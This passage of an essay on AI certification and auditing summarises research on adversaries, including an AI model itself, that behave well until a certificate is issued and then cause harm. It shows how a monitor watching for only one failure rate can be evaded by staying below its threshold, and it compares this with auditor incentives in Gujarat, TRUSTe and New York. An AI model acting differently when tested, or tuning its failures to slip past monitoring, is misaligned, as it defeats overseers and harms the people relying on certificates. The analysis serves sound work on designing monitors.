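The new model in the shop failed its tests openly, but an adversary could make a system behave well until testing ends. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

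Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm such an adversary can do. It need not be the AI itself. It could be an outsider who controls some of what an AI agent reads, such as messages from other software. The result holds under these conditions:

- The adversary can tell when the system receives its certificate.
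- Nobody can revoke the certificate.
- Nobody inspects the system's behaviour afterwards.
- While the adversary holds back, everything the evaluator can see follows the same pattern as in a system with no adversary. Matching the average failure rate is not enough.
- The adversary keeps its access and can cause harm once it acts.

The proof compares a clean system with one containing an adversary that waits for certification before acting. Until the certificate is issued, the evaluator sees the same behaviour from both, so any test must pass both equally often. Asking more questions, choosing them at random or adapting them to earlier answers does not help.

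An evaluator could escape the problem by failing every system, so Singh requires that clean systems pass with a probability of at least 1 − γ. Let H be the number of tasks that the certificate allows, v the chance of harm on each task during an attack, and p the chance without one. The adversary can then cause an expected number of extra harmful events of at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Suppose a certificate covers 1,000 tasks, an attack raises the chance of harm from 1% to 30%, and clean systems pass 95% of the time. The adversary can then cause about 276 extra harmful events. Making the test ten times as long would not change that number if clean systems still passed at the same rate.

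This is a worst case and gives no estimate of how common such adversaries are. Testing still catches ordinary faults and careless attackers. But the conditions are plausible, since it is usually easy to tell when a system has gone into use, and Astra sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Deeper access may help against an adversary inside the model, which would have to disguise the model's internal activity as well as its answers, but it would not help against an outsider who has not yet sent the agent anything.

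The formula also shows a weakness in expiry dates. A certificate for 100 tasks limits the extra harm to about 28 events. But if renewal depends only on another test, the adversary can behave well during every test and attack in between, so ten short certificates would allow roughly as much harm as one long one. Whoever renews the certificate has to look at what happened while the system was in use to limit this kind of adversary.

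### What a monitor needs

Singh also shows that continued monitoring can limit the harm. Somebody has to keep records of outcomes after certification that the adversary cannot alter. The monitor needs a reference failure rate, fixed in advance, and the power to revoke the certificate permanently. It must also check for a range of higher failure rates. Under these conditions, the harm above the reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. A hundred times as many tasks would allow a little over ten times as much extra harm, instead of a hundred times as much.

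Looking for only one higher rate leaves a gap. Suppose a monitor tries to distinguish a normal failure rate of 1% from an attack that causes 20%. Every success is evidence for the normal rate, with a weight of ln(0.99/0.80), or about 0.21. Every failure is evidence for an attack, with a weight of ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. The two kinds of evidence balance when the failure rate is

0.21 / (0.21 + 3.0) ≈ 6.6%

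An adversary who kept failures at 5% could therefore probably go undetected indefinitely, causing 40 extra failures in every 1,000 tasks. A monitor that also tested for rates such as 3%, 5% and 10% would eventually catch the adversary.

Singh tested the better kind of monitor against an adversary that could see its rule and its current score. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. The system also completed fewer tasks, because revocation stopped it from working.

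A monitor can count only harm that somebody notices. A wrong refund appears in the shop's accounts, but stolen customer data may go unnoticed for a year. A limit on total harm also helps little if the first harmful event is a disaster. Fixed restrictions, such as the £200 cap, are valuable because they work before anyone has detected an attack.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on outside auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must pay for a yearly pollution audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 factories over two years. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.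 In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so hiring better auditors doesn't fully explain the difference.

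The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The researchers changed several rules together, so we cannot tell from their main result which mattered most. Soot is also easier to measure than an AI model's safety, and an engineer can quickly settle who was right by repeating a reading. Still, the experiment is a warning for Illinois and California, where developers will choose and pay their auditors. Both states forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. PIP, the maker of the faulty breast implants, also paid the notified body that approved them.

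Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Either arrangement would be closer to the Gujarat design, especially if someone other than the developer also assigned the auditor and a second team repeated part of the work.

### Website seals and hiring audits

A voluntary seal can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other sites, using ratings from a service that looked for problems such as spam and unwanted software. The service rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, and 2.5% of the others.

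An unknown site with something to hide may gain much more from a seal than a well-known shop does, so such sites will be overrepresented among a certifier's customers unless it turns them away. Edelman did not find this pattern for the Better Business Bureau's stricter seal. In TRUSTe's defence, its seal concerned privacy practices, so a site could meet its rules and still send spam, but few visitors would have known that.

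TRUSTe's certificates were supposed to be renewed yearly. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. California's IVOs could also be tempted to skip checks, since a lenient verifier may win more customers. The state's main protection against this is its power to remove an IVO.

Compulsory yearly audits can yield few public reports when enforcement is weak, as in New York City. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit from the past year to use certain automated hiring tools. They must publish a summary of how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, but the law sets no pass mark. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports.

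The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs no audit if it doesn't use such a tool or if the tool has only a small influence on its decisions, and the employer itself judges how much influence the tool has. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the rules.

New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Rejected applicants rarely know enough about a hiring tool to complain, so a city that waits for complaints will miss most violations. Illinois has an easier task because its law covers only a few very large developers, and officials can check whether each has published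 a report.

### The cost of checking all the time

Continuous checks raise false alarms. If a daily test wrongly shows a decline 5% of the time, a sound system will lose its certificate about 18 times a year. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would cut this to about once every three years, but the auditor would then need more tests each day or more time to detect a real decline. A sensible compromise is to run more tests after a weak alarm and downgrade the certificate only if they confirm the problem.

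Supervising the auditors also costs money. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year to run an earlier version of the register. The final law lets the state recover its costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors shared a bill of that size, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accountancy firm could afford this, but a university laboratory probably could not, so developers would have fewer independent experts to choose from.

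### When users stop checking

A certificate can also make people less careful. Suppose an uncertified AI assistant in a hospital gives wrong answers 5% of the time and nurses catch 80% of them. Mistakes then reach patients in 1% of cases. A certified assistant is wrong only 3% of the time, but the nurses trust it more and catch only 60% of its mistakes, so mistakes reach patients in 1.2% of cases. Patients would be better off with the certified assistant only if nurses caught more than two-thirds of its mistakes.

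These numbers are invented, but a hospital could measure its own by planting a few errors in a training exercise and counting how many the nurses notice. California's laws require the state to say on its website that it does not endorse any AI model or auditor, but a busy nurse is unlikely to read that.

Someone who saw a certificate in March may not hear that it lapsed in July, so it is safer to build the downgrade into the system than to announce it on a web page. In the furniture shop, the assistant can no longer pay refunds as soon as the finding lapses, which protects customers and staff even if none of them knows the certificate has changed.
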